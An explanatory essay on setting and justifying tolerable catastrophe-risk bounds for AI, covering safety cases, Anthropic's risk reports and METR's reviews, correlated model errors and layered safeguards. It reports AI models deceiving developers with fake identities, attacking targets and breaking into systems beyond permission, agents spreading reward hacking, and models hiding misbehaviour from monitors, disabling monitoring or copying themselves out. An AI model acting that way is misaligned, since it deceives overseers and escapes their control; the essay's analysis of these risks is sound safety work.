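Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how often harm is tolerable. Russell wants governments to certify AI models before release. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview with him, reports that he compared the models to airliners, which nobody may operate without long trials and a safety certificate. He also criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called for compulsory certification instead.

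For now, companies mostly write their own standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has sections on what its risk reports should contain and how outsiders should review them. A company that profits from releasing a model has a reason to choose a lenient bound or underestimate the risk. A government could choose the bound instead, but it would still depend on the company for much of the evidence.

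That evidence is much weaker than the evidence about reactors. Nuclear engineers build up an estimate of a plant's risk from its parts, using records of how often pumps fail to start or valves stick. They can also check the estimate against history. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with at least five core meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is somewhat worse than the present American target, although many of the reactors were old designs.

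Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, or a list of parts whose failure rates would add up to the risk from a language model. Each new model may also behave differently from the last. Estimates therefore rest largely on personal judgement, and they depend on what people do next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is quoted in Transformer as saying the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". He has also written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

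### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a particular use is acceptably low. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil rigs write them. An AI developer might start by breaking a risk into factors. Suppose the claim is that a model used inside the company has at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The developer could argue that

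- the chance that the model has dangerous hidden aims is at most 5%,
- the chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic within a year is at most 10%, and
- the chance that such an attempt would get past every safeguard is at most 2%.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This estimate holds only if the second and third figures are right for a model with hidden aims. Safeguards that stop 98% of ordinary errors might stop only half of the deliberate attempts by a model that has studied them, which would make the risk 25 times as high.

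Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), plan to make arguments of this kind. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. To make hidden aims less likely, developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they could not assess alone. Because that training may fail, they also restrict and monitor the model, much as a company would an employee it did not trust, so that a harmful attempt is less likely to succeed. The approach assumes that AI will not suddenly become much more capable, so developers can test their defences on weaker systems.

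### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a long public example of such an argument. The part about misalignment makes eight numbered claims, which express likelihood in words. The first is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. Others concern known misalignment and misalignment that Anthropic may have missed. Anthropic considers severe unknown misalignment across most situations "very unlikely", and thinks that if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also treats reversible threats separately from irreversible ones.

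Four kinds of evidence support the "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, a review of how the models were trained, and tests of their alignment. None of these alone supports more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and has two tests that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, passing both lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. But if a misaligned model that passes one test always passes the other, passing both lowers the chance only to about 5%, the same as passing one.

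Claim 7 is that Anthropic's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that its account of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe omits nothing important. This part of the safety case relies on the developers' foresight, just as a proof does. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong. Models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes, dangerous abilities and tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow, and misalignment that occurs only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

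Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was "low", up from "very low" in its earlier assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. These failures were recoverable, and Anthropic used them to correct its estimate. But "low" and "very low" don't specify how many catastrophes to expect per year, so nobody can compare them with the target for reactors.

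Outside reviewers have sometimes accepted Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the arguments for them. METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is some evidence that the model lacked dangerous hidden abilities, but it cannot establish a low yearly rate of catastrophe. By the rule of three, six weeks without a catastrophe supports only a rate below about 26 a year.

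METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

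Anthropic shared much more non-public information for METR's November 2026 review of the August report's claims about automated research and development. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If so, a safety case can be right about current risk and still miss the point at which stricter precautions should begin.

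### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

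The decision shows that a company will sometimes cancel a release because of test results. But being no worse than the previous model is a weak standard if the previous model was dangerous. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) cites AISI's tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, created fake identities to deceive developers, and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real in its own reasoning.

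Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not be the one to make it. Companies have strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and a competitor might not show the same restraint. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for future versions while it worked on the failings. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests. This suggests OpenAI had reduced at least one kind of misbehaviour, though the tests did not measure catastrophic risk.

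According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's fuller account of the interview reports that he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the term has led people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he calls unattainable. He also objects to treating alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run. Russell has therefore given up on perfect alignment, but he still demands an extremely low risk. These positions are consistent because a machine that is unsure what people want may still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

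### Safeguards that fail together

Most proposals for reaching a low bound rely on several layers of protection. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of harmful actions let only one in 10,000 through if they fail independently. But if the second misses half of what the first misses, one in 200 gets through.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions were reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same hard inputs.

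Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

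This is a problem for a developer who wants one model to check another, because a checker that shares a mistake will approve it. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could help find gaps in the argument. The review is much less useful as an independent safeguard, since Claude may have the same blind spots as the models under assessment or the models that helped produce the evidence.

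Agents can also lead one another to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

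Suppose each of two agents would cheat on 2% of tasks on its own. If they cheated independently, both would cheat on one task in 2,500. If the second cheated 44% of the time when the first did, both would cheat on about one task in 114. A developer who tested the agents separately would miss this correlation. The agents that hacked Hugging Face also treated others' participation as a reason to continue.

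A layer can also fail because it isn't running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, ending in April 2026, these filters did not run on traffic from the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but doesn't run on 5% of the traffic, it misses about 6% of dangerous requests overall, assuming they are spread evenly. Improving the filter would make little difference until somebody noticed the gap.

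Extra layers can still help. Safeguards of different kinds probably share fewer weaknesses than several copies of one model. For example, a rule that blocks network access does not depend on anyone's judgement about whether a message is harmful. But a safety case has to include evidence of how the second layer performs on the failures that get past the first, and developers can get that evidence only by testing the layers together.

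### Letting different agents check one another

Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and their colleagues, whose attempted proof that perfect alignment is impossible fails, propose a more ambitious use of diversity. They suggest that people should accept some misalignment and manage it with a varied population of AI systems. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) compares this to an ecosystem. Each system would be partly aligned with different human values, none would dominate, and if one started behaving harmfully, others would counteract it.

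To test the idea, the researchers gave language models different roles, with some putting human welfare first, some putting the environment first, and some having no particular values. The models then discussed ethically provocative questions while the researchers tried to push them towards extreme opinions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this resistance also made them harder to correct once they held one. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers consider the more resilient arrangement.

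The proposal does not depend on the faulty proof, since checks and balances could be a good idea whether or not perfect alignment is possible. The problem is that it relies on agents being open to influence. An agent that changes its mind when another corrects it may also change its mind when another sets a bad example, and Vaid's results suggest that bad examples spread easily. The experiments also measured opinions, which people can let agents debate at length. If an agent can do something irreversible in a few seconds, the others may have no time to persuade it not to.

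Different roles don't guarantee different mistakes either. Two copies of one model may disagree about whether welfare or the environment matters more and still share a false belief about whether a network connection is real. Models from different companies would provide more variety, but Kim and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt that this would be enough. Working together can also make agents less aligned. In an experiment Großmann cites, organisations of several agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic gives Claude, achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

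Zenil's idea is most promising where agents watch for specific violations and report them to people. A monitor can then help without having to win an argument with the agent it watches, and people can measure how many violations it misses. This would need some central rules about who may stop whom, but the researchers want an ecosystem without central control.

### Catching failures and recovering from them

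Windows on Theory argues that detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than preventing it, and quotes the computer scientist Butler Lampson's remark that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. Suppose an attacker needs one answer that a model usually refuses to give, and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting it. Over 50 independent attempts, the attacker has a 92% chance of success. But if each attempt also has a 5% chance of alerting an investigator, the chance of an alert within those 50 attempts is also 92%. Repeated attempts therefore increase the attacker's risk of being caught, provided that someone investigates in time and that the attacker has not found a wording the monitor always misses.

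Großmann is less confident in monitoring. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour, and audits of monitoring systems already in use have found gaps in coverage. Individually acceptable actions may also cause harm through their effects on society. In one example, a program sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the program sends still more of them. This can happen even if every record is accurate, and a monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would not detect the problem.

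Großmann therefore wants people to keep monitoring AI's effects on society after its release instead of relying on a single certificate. Those who deploy agents or give them resources should stay identifiable and accountable for the results. If agents begin to flood a public body with applications, the developers and that body should work out a response together. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment, which may never come, could delay measures that are already needed.

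Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar recommendation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

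Resilience makes failures easier to undo, so it lowers the chance that a given failure becomes a catastrophe. It can also help against failures that nobody foresaw. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can cope with computer failures from many different causes, including ones its managers did not expect. But resilience works only while people can still act. A backup plan for hospitals would do little against an AI system that had taken control of the institutions meant to carry it out.

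### If the first catastrophe is also the last

Some researchers have become more optimistic because developers have been able to learn from failures. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who had launched Britain's programme to build guaranteed safe AI, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, left his AI safety job a month earlier because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and still recover.

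Dalrymple's new estimate of 5% is about a seventh of the old one, but it is still very high by the standards of other industries. Spread evenly over 50 years, it is about one in 1,000 per year. Reaching one in a million per year would take a further 1,000-fold reduction.

Others doubt that people can learn much about more capable systems from the experience so far. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also believes in improving safeguards step by step, but told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models reach that level. Yudkowsky still fears that there will not be enough time to learn by trial and error.

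If he is right, a bound on the yearly risk of extinction may mean very little. Regulators can compare their target for core damage with actual accidents and tighten their rules if reactors do worse. Nobody could do this for extinction, because the first clear evidence that the bound was wrong would be extinction itself. If a company claimed a risk of one in a million per year and the true figure were one in 100, people would most likely see several decades without a catastrophe and take them as confirmation of the company's claim.

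People sometimes estimate the risk of disasters they have never experienced. Astronomers can estimate how often a giant asteroid hits the earth by counting craters and smaller asteroids. AI developers could similarly set limits for events that would probably come before a catastrophe, such as a model disabling its monitoring or copying itself to an outside computer. They can survive and count such events, and stop using a model that exceeds the limit. But unlike an asteroid, a model may behave differently when it is watched. A model that planned to act only once it was sure to succeed might cause none of these smaller incidents, and its record would then look the same as a safe model's.
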